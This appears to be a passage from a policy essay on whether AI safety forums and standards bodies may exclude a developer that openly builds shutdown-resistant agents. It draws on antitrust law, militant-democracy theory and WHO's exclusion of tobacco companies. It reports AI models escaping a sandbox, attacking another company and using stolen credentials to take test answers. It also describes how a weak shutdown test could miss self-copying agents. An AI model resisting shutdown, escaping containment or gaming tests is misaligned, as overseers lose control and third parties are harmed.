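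The answer could change if the group circulated urgent warnings that nobody could get elsewhere. Suppose an attack works on every large model, and the members learn how to block it two months before the company does. Customers might reasonably leave the company in that time, and the warnings would start to look essential to competition. The group could lower its legal risk by sending the company the fix without giving it a seat. It could leave out any details that would help someone build an agent that resists shutdown.

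In another hypothetical case, the same ten laboratories run a body that certifies models. Hospitals, banks and insurers, which together account for 70 per cent of the company's sales, insist on the certificate. The body refuses to test the company's models, again because of what the chief executive said.

The company now loses most of its market because of its rivals' decision. The certificate is probably essential to effective competition, so the company could ask the court to apply the per se rule. Its case would be closest to *Radiant Burners* if the customers sat on the body and had agreed to buy only certified models. If each hospital had independently decided to require the certificate, they would not be part of a boycott, but the laboratories would still have to explain why they refused the test.

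If the body qualified under the 2004 Act, courts would have to judge its standards work under the rule of reason, but the ten laboratories would have no such guarantee. In Europe, the company could rely on the sports cases, because its competitors would be deciding whether it could reach most of its customers. The body would need to have published its criteria in advance and also applied them to its own members. A chief executive's statement about regulators would be a weak criterion for judging whether a particular model was safe.

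The body could have protected itself by testing the company's models for the same fee and under the same rules as everyone else's, even if it denied the company a vote. The company would then have a chance to earn the certificate, but the laboratories would still have to defend the tests, especially if they had designed them to make the company fail.

One of those rules might require that an operator be able to shut the system down within an hour of receiving a court order. The company's unstoppable agents would fail that test, and the body could refuse to certify them for that reason. But the company might also sell translation software that anyone can switch off. If that software passed, the chief executive's statements about the agents would not be a good reason to refuse it a certificate.

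## The argument for exclusion and the objections to it

Competition law would probably let the ten laboratories keep the company in the opening case out of their monthly discussion group. It doesn't tell them whether they should. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The body exists to support oversight.
2. The developer aims to defeat oversight.
3. A seat gives the developer means to do so.
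4. Exclusion removes those means at an acceptable cost.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false, however alarming the developer is. For example, a hostile company gains very little from a seat on a committee that already publishes everything, so excluding it would achieve very little.

### Who decides what the body is for

A body's founders usually write its statement of purpose, and they often compete with the companies that apply later. If they can also exclude anyone who opposes that purpose, they can keep out a rival, without naming it, by describing the purpose in terms the rival can't accept.

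Commercial interests can easily influence an organisation's mission. The chipmaker Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open-source tools for AI security. Nvidia's founding statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, promises defenders "open, frontier tools they can trust and control" and warns governments against blanket restrictions on open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Nvidia stands to gain when more organisations run their own models, because they need chips to do so. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, describes wider competition in "chips, applications, and services" as a benefit of openness.

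The founding statement says the world needs closed models too, so a laboratory like Anthropic could presumably join. A slightly narrower mission, under which only open systems counted as secure, would keep Anthropic out. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could instead exclude all developers of open models. It could decide that a safe developer must be able to withdraw a model after release, which is impossible once other people have downloaded copies.

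Existing members also have a selfish reason to exclude newcomers. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), a chapter on who should vote in elections, recalls that middle-class Britons who won the vote in the nineteenth century were reluctant to share it because new voters would dilute their power. A ninth AI producer on a committee likewise dilutes the power of the other eight. A body also might not say whom it wants to keep out. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said of the alliance that there were companies and organisations "that you may not want to be part of this", but he did not name them.

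Founders have less room to rig a body's purpose when someone else sets it. The European committee JTC 21 writes its AI Act standards at the European Commission's request, so it can point to a public mandate when it claims to support oversight. The planned Authority has no such mandate. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA's self-regulation works only because a federal regulator supervises it, and that the Authority is unlikely to get equivalent supervision.

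The Authority's planners have at least considered outsiders for senior posts. 李 reports that they discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who runs the AI research non-profit METR, among others, but had not yet approached everyone on their list. Such people might resist a self-serving reading of the purpose, but the laboratories would still fund the organisation.

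Founders who lack a public mandate can still write the purpose before they know who will apply, and agree to lose their own seats if they ever do what they forbid others to do. The company in the opening case would conflict with almost any honestly written purpose that mentioned oversight, so its complaint that the terms were rigged would be fairly weak. A developer that accepts oversight but disagrees with the founders about how to make models safe would have a much stronger complaint.

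### Whether the developer would work against the body

A company that wants to escape regulators may still want good tests, because it and its customers need to know whether its agents work. Its engineers might do honest work on a standards committee for years while its chief executive publicly argues for freedom from the state.

But regulators use tests to decide when to act, so a company that depends on regulators being unable to act has an interest in a test that misses what it builds. That interest is strong if the committee is writing a test of whether an operator can shut an agent down, and close to nil if it is measuring how well models translate Portuguese. Whether the second premise is true of a developer can therefore depend on the committee. The premise also doesn't establish how likely the developer is to act on its interest. That likelihood matters a good deal, as it does in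 the old question of whether a tolerant society must tolerate the intolerant.

Rivals could also stretch this premise to cover open-source developers. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, it cannot shut down every copy, even if ordered to. Nvidia recommends open systems because they have "no single point of failure", which a hostile reader could take as a promise that nobody will be able to stop them.

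The attack that preceded the alliance suggests a more ordinary reason for wanting that kind of control. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Raj reports in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that Hugging Face said it turned to a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards on leading American models made them less useful for its defence. Nvidia says Hugging Face ran that model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 actions by the intruders and contained them. Nvidia has an interest in telling the story this way, but Hugging Face plainly wanted a tool it could rely on in an emergency, and a court could still have ordered it to stop using that tool.

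Publishing weights doesn't show that a developer aims to defeat oversight, unless it is part of a declared plan to put the copies beyond any authority's reach.

### What a seat adds to a published draft

The alliance is a good example of how much an outsider can do. On 4 August it proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. They posted the proposal for comment on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI and the company in the opening case could both read the whole proposal and object to any part of it without joining.

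At some bodies, membership adds even less. OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), which governs a group whose work the alliance builds on, makes the foundation's technical projects "open to anyone, regardless of membership". If the foundation refused membership to a hostile developer, the developer's engineers could still work on the software.

A developer could abuse a seat in at least four ways, and publication affects each of them differently:

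| Abuse | What an outsider can do with a published draft | What a seat adds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the tests | Study the method and train a model to pass | Hidden questions, trial results and confidential incident reports |
| Weakening the text | Propose softer wording in a comment | A hand in the wording before outsiders see it, and perhaps a vote |
| Delaying the text | Send in comments that somebody has to read | Objections at every meeting, or control of the timetable through an office |
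| Borrowing credibility | Boast of having commented | A place on the list of members |

The risk that a developer would use its membership to learn the tests is the best reason to exclude it from some bodies, but a poor reason to exclude it from those that publish their methods, since anyone can read them. Giving such a developer SAFE's incident reports would be much more dangerous, because they would describe which controls on AI agents had failed and how.

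A few words may be enough to weaken a text. Suppose the rule requiring shutdown within an hour of a court order is still a draft, and an engineer suggests adding "where technically feasible". The phrase sounds reasonable, but it exempts exactly those agents whose makers have ensured they can't be shut down. The engineer's company could suggest it in a public comment, but other readers would see it and could object. In a small drafting group late in the day, it might go through without much discussion.

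Exclusion does least to prevent delay. A company with good language models can produce a thousand plausible comments in an afternoon, and it doesn't need to be a member to submit them. The drafters could respond by grouping similar comments and answering them together, but they would have to do this whether or not the company was a member.

Credibility is almost the opposite case, since an outsider gets very little of it from a body it hasn't joined. Nvidia's founding statement now lists more than a hundred organisations as "inaugural partners", including many that joined after the launch. A customer reading the list can't tell which of them wrote the proposals and which only signed up. Exclusion would keep the company in the opening case off such a list, though a body could also solve much of this problem by publishing what each member had contributed.

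Critics of exclusion can fairly say that a seat often gives a developer less than people suppose, particularly when the developer can hire a consultant who already has one. This objection is weak for groups that share secrets, because carelessly admitting one developer could expose every member.

### The knowledge and contact a body would lose

The engineers who build a strange system usually understand it best, so a forum that excludes them can lose that knowledge. SAFE already faces this problem, although it has excluded no one. SiliconANGLE reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and attacked Hugging Face, using stolen credentials to take test answers. It also reports that three Anthropic models attacked outside targets that summer because a configuration error had left their tests connected to the internet. Neither laboratory had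 joined the alliance.

Both published accounts of what had happened. But SAFE's drafters also want to hear about near misses, which a company has much less reason to publish. If OpenAI stops an agent just before it reaches somebody else's server, perhaps only OpenAI's staff will know. A body that excluded a developer of unstoppable agents would have the same trouble learning about that developer's near misses.

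A hostile developer's information is less useful than a friendly one's, though, because the body has to check it. The company might describe nine weaknesses accurately and omit a tenth. Its engineers could still help a committee that can test their claims independently, but a committee that has to take their word for everything might be better off without them.

The loss of contact is also easy to exaggerate. A committee seat gives the other members a chance to question the company's engineers, but no right to examine its models. Regulators could still inspect the company if they had the power to, and other meetings would go on. Companies absent from one body often meet in another. Nvidia and SpaceX, both founders of the alliance, joined OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the 3 December meeting on the White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI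 accord on Thursday* (2026). All of these companies except SpaceX had also helped found the earlier Coalition for Secure AI (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

A company excluded by every standards body and safety forum would be in a different position from one excluded by only some of them. BetaKit reports that the signatories of the Paris call on AI safety declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That may be true without obliging each of them to work with a company that has promised to defeat the effort. But it suggests that somebody should keep talking to that company, perhaps a government institute rather than its competitors.

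### People who had no say

A body that shuts a developer out of writing a rule has a weaker moral claim to the developer's obedience. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces this idea to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Political theorists now discuss it as the principle of affected interests, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

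In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin prefers the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should help to make it over the rule that only people bound by a law should help to make it. A national fishing quota, for example, affects foreign fishermen even though it doesn't bind them. A voluntary AI standard binds nobody, but if hospitals buy only certified models, it affects every developer that wants to sell to hospitals.

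Goodin found that the most obvious version of the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what the group decides depends on who belongs to it. Suppose a committee must choose between a strict threshold that the company's agents would fail and a lax one that every product on the market would pass. If it excludes the company and picks the lax threshold, it can say afterwards that the decision never affected the company, which therefore had no claim to take part. If it picks the strict one, the company had a claim all along. The committee can't use this rule to decide whom to admit, because it has to admit members before it decides anything.

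Goodin's solution was to count everyone whom any possible decision could affect. That includes the company, whichever threshold the committee picks, as well as the hospital's patients. Once the question of who sets the agenda comes up, it includes practically everyone in the world. Goodin accepted that such an electorate was impossible and suggested, as a second best, that international law might require decision-makers to compensate the outsiders they affect.

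The principle therefore supports the company less than it might hope, because the people its agents could injure have at least as good a claim to be heard, and most of them have no seat either. Austin cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, and complains that a handful of executives and officials are making the decisions in private. The Authority would not resolve this complaint by admitting one more AI company.

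Warren reads the principle more narrowly, as protecting people's essential interests in directing and developing their own lives. On this reading, the more a person has at stake, the stronger their claim to a say. A company presumably has such interests only through its staff and customers, so its loss of a vote matters less in itself than a user's loss of protection. Warren also discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of several people who want to marry someone who loves somebody else. That person's choice of spouse affects all the suitors, but none of them gets a vote. Similarly, a forum's choice of whom to confide in may disappoint a company without entitling it to join.

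A claim to be heard also need not be a claim to an equal vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the principle, points out that if people's rights to participate depend on their interests, it is far from obvious that those rights should be equal. A committee could reasonably let the company argue against a threshold but deny it a vote.

*Defining the demos* goes further and rejects the idea that democracy requires a vote for everyone with an interest at stake. It instead proposes limits on what a group may do to others, much as the law lets individuals run their own lives provided they don't injure anyone. This seems the most practical approach for a private safety forum. Members could decide whom to admit as long as they did not try to impose their rules on a developer they had refused or cut it off from its customers. If a government later turned the forum's rules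 into law, the government would owe the developer a separate hearing.

### Rival bodies

An excluded developer may join or set up another body, and the alliance shows how quickly that can happen. Raj lists 37 founding members at the launch on 27 July. SiliconANGLE counts only about two dozen, but reports more than 120 members by 4 August. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, on 2 September, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). In October Weatherford said hundreds more companies were waiting for the foundation to vet them.

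OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not on the founding list and still had not joined in October. Nobody has shown that the alliance excluded them. When asked why OpenAI was missing, Weatherford mentioned the queue and said that several big companies had not signed up. Tech.eu says OpenAI and Google had reportedly signed the open letter that led to the alliance, so they were not hostile to its aims. They may not have applied, or may have preferred to work on their own Authority.

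The alliance is therefore good evidence that a parallel body can form within days, but not of how excluded developers behave. It also had advantages that the company in the opening case would lack. Nvidia could call on large customers and partners. The alliance built on the Linux Foundation's existing security work, and members brought tools they had already written, such as Microsoft's PyRIT, a kit for finding weaknesses in AI systems. Banks and card companies would be much more reluctant to join a body led by a firm that had promised to escape regulators.

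Membership figures are also a poor measure of how much a body does. Weatherford admitted that members would sometimes ask whether sharing information was best for their own company. It is much easier to assemble a list of 120 names than to get members to share the details of an embarrassing failure.

However, even a small and disreputable body could do some harm. A dozen makers of unstoppable agents might issue a safety certificate with an impressive seal, and some buyers wouldn't check who had issued it. Respectable bodies can also undercut one another. Both SAFE and the planned Authority would handle incident reports, so a developer might report to whichever asked fewer questions, and neither would see the whole pattern of failures.

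### A calculation with three options

Invented numbers can illustrate how these drawbacks compare with the danger of abuse. Suppose a developer's participation brings 15 units of benefit, abuse of a full seat does 100 units of harm, and exclusion does 10 units of harm because the developer starts a rival body. Let *p* be the chance that the developer would abuse its seat.

A full seat is then worth 15 − 100*p* on average, while exclusion is worth −10 whatever *p* is. Exclusion is therefore better than a full seat once the chance of abuse exceeds 25 per cent. On these numbers, a body could be right to exclude a developer that would probably not have abused its seat.

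A third option is a restricted seat, which might withhold the hidden test questions. The developer contributes less from this seat, so it is worth 10 units, but the restriction removes 30 per cent of the harm from abuse. Its average value is 10 − 70*p*. It is better than a full seat when *p* is above 5/30, or about 17 per cent, and better than exclusion when *p* is below 20/70, or about 29 per cent. Between those figures, it is the best of the three.

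If the restriction removes 80 per cent of the harm instead, the seat is worth 10 − 20*p*, and exclusion is never better, because even if abuse is certain, the restricted seat is worth −10, the same as exclusion.

| Chance of abuse | Full seat | Restricted seat, 30% of harm removed | Restricted seat, 80% of harm removed | Exclusion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5 | 3 | 8 | −10 |
| 20% | −5 | −4 | 6 | −10 |
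| 40% | −25 | −18 | 2 | −10 |

A body can do more about the quality of the restriction than about the chance of abuse. It can only guess whether the company in the opening case would misuse its seat, but it can find out whether the company could still get the test questions. With these numbers, a restriction that removes less than 20 per cent of the harm is never the best choice, and the body would do better to choose between a full seat and exclusion.

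The calculation assumes that an excluded developer can do harm only through its rival body, which is too optimistic if drafts are public. Suppose a developer intent on abuse could still do 40 units of harm from outside, for example by flooding the drafters with comments. Exclusion would then be worth −10 − 40*p*, and it would beat a full seat only if the chance of abuse exceeded about 42 per cent, instead of 25.

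It also treats abuse as a single event with a known amount of harm. A month's delay is very different from a leaked method of attack, which no later decision can undo. If the likely abuse is mild and easy to notice, the body could admit the developer and expel it at the first offence, which makes a full seat more attractive than it appears from the figures. Expulsion would not help against a company that copies every confidential report on its first day.

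Another problem is that the people estimating *p* on an industry committee may be the developer's competitors, who gain customers if the estimate is high. They will naturally count harm to themselves more carefully than harm to the developer's users, who may miss a security warning because of the exclusion. The model also leaves out the effect on later applicants, who may learn from the case not to disclose their intentions.

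Finally, the calculation leaves out fairness. A developer excluded because of a 30 per cent chance that it would abuse its seat loses its place over something it has not done and probably would not do.

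## Whether a declared aim alone can justify exclusion

Political thinkers have argued about this kind of unfairness since the 1930s, mostly over parties that compete in elections and promise to abolish them. European courts have had to decide when a state may ban such a party. Like the company in the opening case, the party may have announced a hostile aim but not yet acted on it.

### Loewenstein's militant democracy

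The case for banning these parties goes back to Karl Loewenstein, a German legal scholar who moved to the United States after Hitler took power. His *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937) describes how fascist parties used free speech, free assembly and parliamentary seats to make democratic government unworkable. He called the machinery of democracy a "Trojan horse" and blamed a legal formalism that treated parties equally even when they rejected democracy's rules.

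Loewenstein took seriously the objection that governments cannot suppress an idea. Germany had outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats recovered once the ban ended. He replied that fascism was only a technique for winning power, and that a state could defeat it by countering each of its tactics. He therefore favoured laws against private armies and political uniforms, as well as outright bans.

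Loewenstein's reply gives a standards committee only limited help. By his reasoning, the committee has a much better chance of stopping a technique, such as packing a meeting with recruits as the makers of steel conduit did in *Allied Tube*, than of stopping an idea. The belief that no government should control AI is an idea, and some people hold it sincerely.

*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (Loewenstein, 1937) surveys the laws that European democracies had passed by then. Finland banned private armies and uniforms but let a fascist party keep contesting elections, and without them the party soon mattered very little. The approach seems to have worked, and it is the survey's closest parallel to a restricted seat.

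Czechoslovakia went further with a 1933 law that let the government dissolve any party it thought likely to endanger the state, and that treated membership of a subversive association as sufficient evidence of guilt. Konrad Henlein then gathered the German nationalists into a new party that scrupulously obeyed the law. In 1935 it won the support of almost 70 per cent of the country's German population. Loewenstein counted the law as a success, partly because it had kept the party from arming itself, but in 1938 Henlein's party helped Hitler break up the country. The law had led the nationalists to speak more carefully, and a conventional laboratory would probably do the same if committees punished it for declaring its aims.

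Austria shows how a government can misuse these powers. In May 1933 it imposed a seemingly impartial ban on subversive movements of every kind. Nine months later it crushed the Socialists, whom Loewenstein described as intensely loyal to constitutional government. He condemned this, but praised Estonia's president for preserving democracy "by undemocratic methods". He expected full democracy to return to Estonia, but it had not done so when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940.

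In *Democracy constrained or militant*, Croce (2024) regards Loewenstein's model as a form of conservatism that can itself harm democracy. A standards body faces a milder version of this danger, because members who defend a test against a hostile newcomer may also end up defending the test's mistakes.

### Popper, Rawls and Kirshner

Karl Popper described the "paradox of tolerance" in a single note in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), writing that a society that tolerates the intolerant without limit will eventually lose its tolerance. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant ideas as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed a right to suppress movements that refuse to argue and teach their followers to use fists or pistols instead.

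Popper ends his note by writing that any movement preaching intolerance "places itself outside the law", and that the law should treat incitement to intolerance as it treats incitement to murder (quoted in Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*). In *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, Mounk concludes that Popper did not advocate censorship, which fits most of the note but not this ending. The note therefore contains two thresholds, and a movement could cross the stricter one through speech alone.

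The company in the opening case has not crossed the first threshold if its engineers answer objections and accept experimental results. A technical committee is also one of the better places to rely on argument, because its members can often settle a dispute by running a test. The second threshold also applies poorly to the company, because a plan to keep software away from regulators doesn't incite anyone to persecute or attack others.

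In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that an intolerant sect may not complain when others refuse to tolerate it, because people may complain only when someone breaks a principle that they accept themselves. But he did not think this alone entitled the tolerant to suppress the sect. They may restrict its freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

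Suppose the company complains that the committee excluded it under a rule it never agreed to. The other members could reply that the company's chief executive recognises no outside rules, so the complaint is hard to take seriously. On Rawls's view, this reply would answer the complaint, but the members would still need to show that admitting the company would be dangerous.

Rawls was also fairly optimistic about the intolerant. He thought that people who live under just institutions tend to become attached to them, unless a sect is already strong enough to impose its will or grows too fast for that attachment to form. I doubt this applies as well to companies as to citizens. An engineer who spends three years on a committee may come to respect its work, but the chief executive and the investors, who never attend, set the company's aims. AI companies can also grow very fast, which could put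 them under Rawls's second exception.

Kirshner (2014), in *A Theory of Militant Democracy*, defends the rights of democracy's opponents more directly. Duke Today's *New Book Looks at Political Ethics of Undemocratic Groups and Democracy* (2013) summarises his argument that a state may exclude an antidemocratic group when its participation threatens other people's rights or endangers representative government. Otherwise, the state should make every effort to include it.

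Alexander Kirshner has in mind groups that exclude people from membership, keep voters from the polls through violence and intimidation, and undermine democracy. His examples are the Nazi Party and the American Democratic Party between the Civil War and the 1960s. But he thinks the United States was right not to take the vote away from the Dixiecrats, the southern Democrats who opposed their party's civil rights programme in the late 1940s.

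Under Kirshner's approach, a committee would focus on what a company does to the other participants rather than what it says about regulators. A company that threatened to cut off smaller firms' access to its models unless they voted with it would be interfering with their right to take part. The committee would have just as much reason to act if the company's views on regulation were unobjectionable.

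### Refah and the NPD

Courts have treated hostile aims as necessary but usually not sufficient for banning a political party. The two cases below reached opposite results, largely because only one of the parties was close to power.

| | Refah, Turkey | NPD, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Latest national election before the ruling on a ban | About 22% of the vote | 1.3% of the vote |
| Seats | 158 of 450 in the national parliament | None in the national or state parliaments |
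| Main evidence of aims | Speeches by leaders and elected members | The party's political concept and its adherents' behaviour |
| Result | Dissolved in 1998; European court upheld the ban | No ban |

Refah (the Welfare Party) led a coalition government in Turkey from 1996 to 1997. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it for working against secularism, and Refah took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. Neither the party's constitution nor its coalition programme proposed anything undemocratic. The evidence against it was mainly statements by its leaders and elected members, including calls for religious law and hints that they might use force.

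In *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that a party may campaign to change even the constitution if it uses legal and democratic means and the change is compatible with democracy. To decide whether Turkey was entitled to dissolve Refah, the court asked whether the danger was sufficiently imminent, whether the party was responsible for its members' speeches, and whether those speeches gave a clear picture of an undemocratic society that the party wanted to create.

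Imminence was easy to show. An opinion poll in January 1997 put Refah's support at 38 per cent and forecast that it would reach 67 per cent at an election about four years later. The court was cautious about the poll but thought Refah had a real chance of governing alone. It held that a state need not wait for a party to take power and start carrying out its programme.

ICNL's *Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* records that three of the seven judges who first heard the case thought the penalties disproportionate, though all 17 judges of the Grand Chamber later upheld them. By then, former Refah politicians had founded another party and won a national election. The ban had removed an organisation, but many of its politicians and voters had moved to other parties, as happened in Czechoslovakia.

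The National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD) wanted to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* that these aims violated human dignity and democracy, and that the party was working systematically towards them. The court still unanimously refused to ban the party.

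Germany's constitution allows a ban on parties that "seek" to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. The Federal Constitutional Court read this as requiring planned action, because a party ban "does not constitute a prohibition of views or ideology". It also required specific and weighty signs that the party might succeed. The court saw no such signs for the far-right NPD, which held 367 local council seats but whose membership had fallen from 28,000 in 1969 to about 5,000 in 2013.

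*Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018) calls this the "potentiality" criterion. It requires only that the party's success be possible. Using force is a strong sign of this, as is creating a local climate of fear that keeps people out of politics. On its face, the test is less demanding than the European court's imminence test, though the Bundesverfassungsgericht considered the two fully compatible.

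Later in 2017, Germany's parliament created a milder penalty by amending the constitution so that the court could cut off state funding to a hostile party without finding that it might succeed. In January 2024 the court did this to the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years. A declared aim, together with action towards it, could therefore justify withdrawing a benefit even when it could not justify a ban. A standards body could likewise require less evidence to withhold an office or a sensitive document than to exclude a developer completely.

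### Capacity inside a committee

Votes and seats are a reasonable measure of a party's chance of taking over a state, but a company's chance of defeating oversight from inside a committee depends much more on what the committee would give it. One hostile company on a standards body that publishes its drafts and has 27 voters has little more capacity than the NPD had in the German parliament. It can argue and vote, but it needs allies to block anything.

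A group that exchanges confidential warnings can't dismiss the danger a company poses just because the company is small. A company with ten employees could do serious damage with only a login and enough skill to understand a report about how another laboratory's agents escaped their controls.

The declaration also carries more weight in such a group. A company's stated plan to build unstoppable agents is fairly direct evidence that it would be likely to misuse such a report, but much weaker evidence that it would sabotage a published standard on translation quality.

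### How a committee differs from a state

Banning a political party can harm it far more than refusing a company a seat on a committee harms the company. The German upper house, which brought the NPD case, asked the court to dissolve the party, confiscate its assets and forbid anyone to create a substitute. A company that is refused a seat keeps its staff, its money and usually its customers. Citizens can't easily move to another country, but a company can join another body or start one.

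A committee also has a narrower purpose than a democracy. A democracy exists partly so that people with incompatible ideas about how to live can govern themselves together, so it should expect some of them to dislike its institutions. A committee that writes shutdown tests has only that job, and a member who doesn't want shutdown to work rejects the committee's purpose, much as the football enthusiast rejects that of White's chess club.

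Citizens also have political rights simply because they are citizens, whereas a company's place on a standards committee depends on its stake in the subject and the body's rules. So a committee that wants to exclude a company shouldn't need the evidence a court would require before banning a political party.

In other ways, though, exclusion from a committee is harder to justify. If Germany had banned the NPD, its supporters could still have voted for another party. An excluded developer may have nobody on the committee who shares its position, even though regulators or customers will later hold it to the committee's standards. The chess club's rules, by contrast, don't bind people outside the club.

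Who decides is also different. In Germany, politicians can ask for a ban, but the Constitutional Court decides. On an industry committee, the developer's competitors may accuse it, judge it and then gain its customers. *Protecting Popular Self-Government from the People*, a review of newer theories of militant democracy, treats who should decide as one of the field's main problems.

How much evidence a body needs should therefore depend on the exclusion's effects. A discussion group whose conclusions bind nobody could reasonably refuse a company because of a specific and authoritative declaration alone that it aims to evade oversight. But a committee whose standard will carry legal weight should also have evidence that the company would use its seat to damage the standard, because the company will be subject to that standard.

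### Tobacco at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization's (WHO) treatment of tobacco companies is the clearest case of an international body excluding an industry. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control came into force in 2005 and has more than 180 parties. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law.

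In November 2008 the parties adopted guidelines on how to do this. The first principle is that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and those of public health policy. Under the guidelines, governments should keep industry employees off committees that set health policy and off the delegations they send to the treaty's conferences. They should deal with the industry only as far as they must to regulate it, and do so openly.

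WHO's own rules are stricter. Under the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which its member states adopted in 2016, WHO doesn't engage with the tobacco industry or with organisations that work to further the industry's interests. It applies the same ban to the arms industry. The framework calls for particular caution with other industries that affect health, so a food company may face closer checks but not automatic exclusion.

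The guidance on delegations still applied when the treaty's eleventh conference met in Geneva in November 2025. But governments choose their own delegates, and some governments own cigarette companies. China's delegations to earlier conferences included officials of its State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which is closely tied to the state cigarette company. Under the guidelines, governments should treat state-owned companies like any other tobacco company, but the conference has little power to make them do so.

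These rules rest on a judgement about the whole industry's interests, not on any company's declared aim. Cigarette companies didn't announce that they wanted to defeat public health policy, and for decades they publicly denied that their products were harmful. The rules would also exclude a new cigarette company with a clean record, which makes them broader than a rule against AI developers that openly seek to evade oversight.

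### What made the tobacco case strong

Much of the case for excluding tobacco companies rested on their product. Cigarettes harm people who use them as the manufacturer intends, and WHO estimates that tobacco kills up to half of the users who don't quit. A successful health policy reduces smoking and therefore sales, so no compromise can give both sides what they want.

Governments also had unusually good evidence of how the tobacco companies behaved, because lawsuits in the United States had forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 2000 a committee of experts used them to show WHO how companies had tried to subvert its work, partly by paying supposedly independent experts. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major companies had deceived the public for decades about addiction, "light" cigarettes and the dangers of smoking.

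Finally, regulators didn't need the tobacco industry's cooperation to examine its products. They can buy cigarettes in a shop and test them in a laboratory. WHO helped set up an international network of laboratories to do this, so it could still examine what the companies sold after excluding them.

AI developers share these features to very different degrees:

| Feature | Cigarette companies | Most AI developers | The company in the opening case |
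|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in ordinary use | Severe and well established | Varies by product, often slight | Depends on what its agents do |
| Conflict with the body's purpose | Across almost the whole business | Partial, as when a test delays a release | Direct for its unstoppable agents, slight for its translation software |
| Record of deception | Extensive, with court findings | No comparable industry-wide record | None so far |
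| Public statement of a hostile aim | No | No | Yes |
| Independent testing | Fairly easy | Often requires the developer's help | May require its help, which it could refuse |

Most AI developers don't resemble cigarette companies closely enough to justify excluding the whole industry. They are more like food companies, which WHO treats with caution. A developer usually has a commercial reason to make its models reliable and hard to attack, so it can share many aims with the people who test them. Competition may still push it to release a model too early, and a standards body or forum should guard against that.

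The company in the opening case is closer to the tobacco industry in one respect, because a shutdown test directly conflicts with one of its products, which exists to make shutdown impossible. Its chief executive has explained this conflict in public, whereas WHO had to infer the cigarette companies' interests from their products and documents.

A company's declared aim of evading oversight can justify keeping it away from confidential details of shutdown controls. It is a much weaker reason to keep the company's translation engineers out of a group that writes translation tests, because a conflict over one product doesn't show that the company lies to testers or corrupts committees.

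### ISO's tobacco committee

ISO let cigarette companies help write standards for cigarettes while WHO was excluding them. In *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), Stella Bialous and Derek Yach found from the industry's internal documents that companies had worked through CORESTA, an industry research organisation, which supplied much of the science and proposed methods that ISO's tobacco committee later turned into international standards.

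One of those standards covers the machines that measure tar and nicotine. Under the original ISO settings, the machine takes a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, and leaves the ventilation holes in the filter open. Smokers puff harder than that to get the nicotine they want, and often cover the holes with their fingers or lips. A "light" cigarette could therefore produce a low tar reading on the machine but give a smoker far more tar than the packet suggested.

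The US Federal Trade Commission had adopted very similar settings in 1967, so the committee didn't invent this method. The industry's influence helped keep it in international use under ISO's name. In 2018 ISO published a more intense alternative, in which the machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with the holes blocked.

An AI committee could make the same kind of mistake with a shutdown test. Suppose the test runs an agent on one machine with no network connection and checks that the operator can stop it. An agent that normally copies itself to other machines would pass. If the committee's only experts on self-copying agents worked for the companies that sold them, the other members might never notice the omission.

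Companies could gain influence over a standards body without announcing a hostile aim. The cigarette companies sent people to ISO who knew a great deal about smoking machines, and they had much of their influence because few others did. Bialous and Yach concluded that ISO's tobacco standards could not properly guide regulation or support any health claim. They urged health groups to take part in ISO's work directly and through national standards bodies.

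Their recommendation is easier for an ISO committee to follow than a rule like WHO's. ISO can't readily expel an industry whose experts join through national bodies, but those bodies can recruit critics and independent laboratories. In the shutdown example, it might take only one knowledgeable outsider to ask why the network was off. Recruiting outsiders would also protect the test against developers that never say anything hostile.

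### The industry's objections

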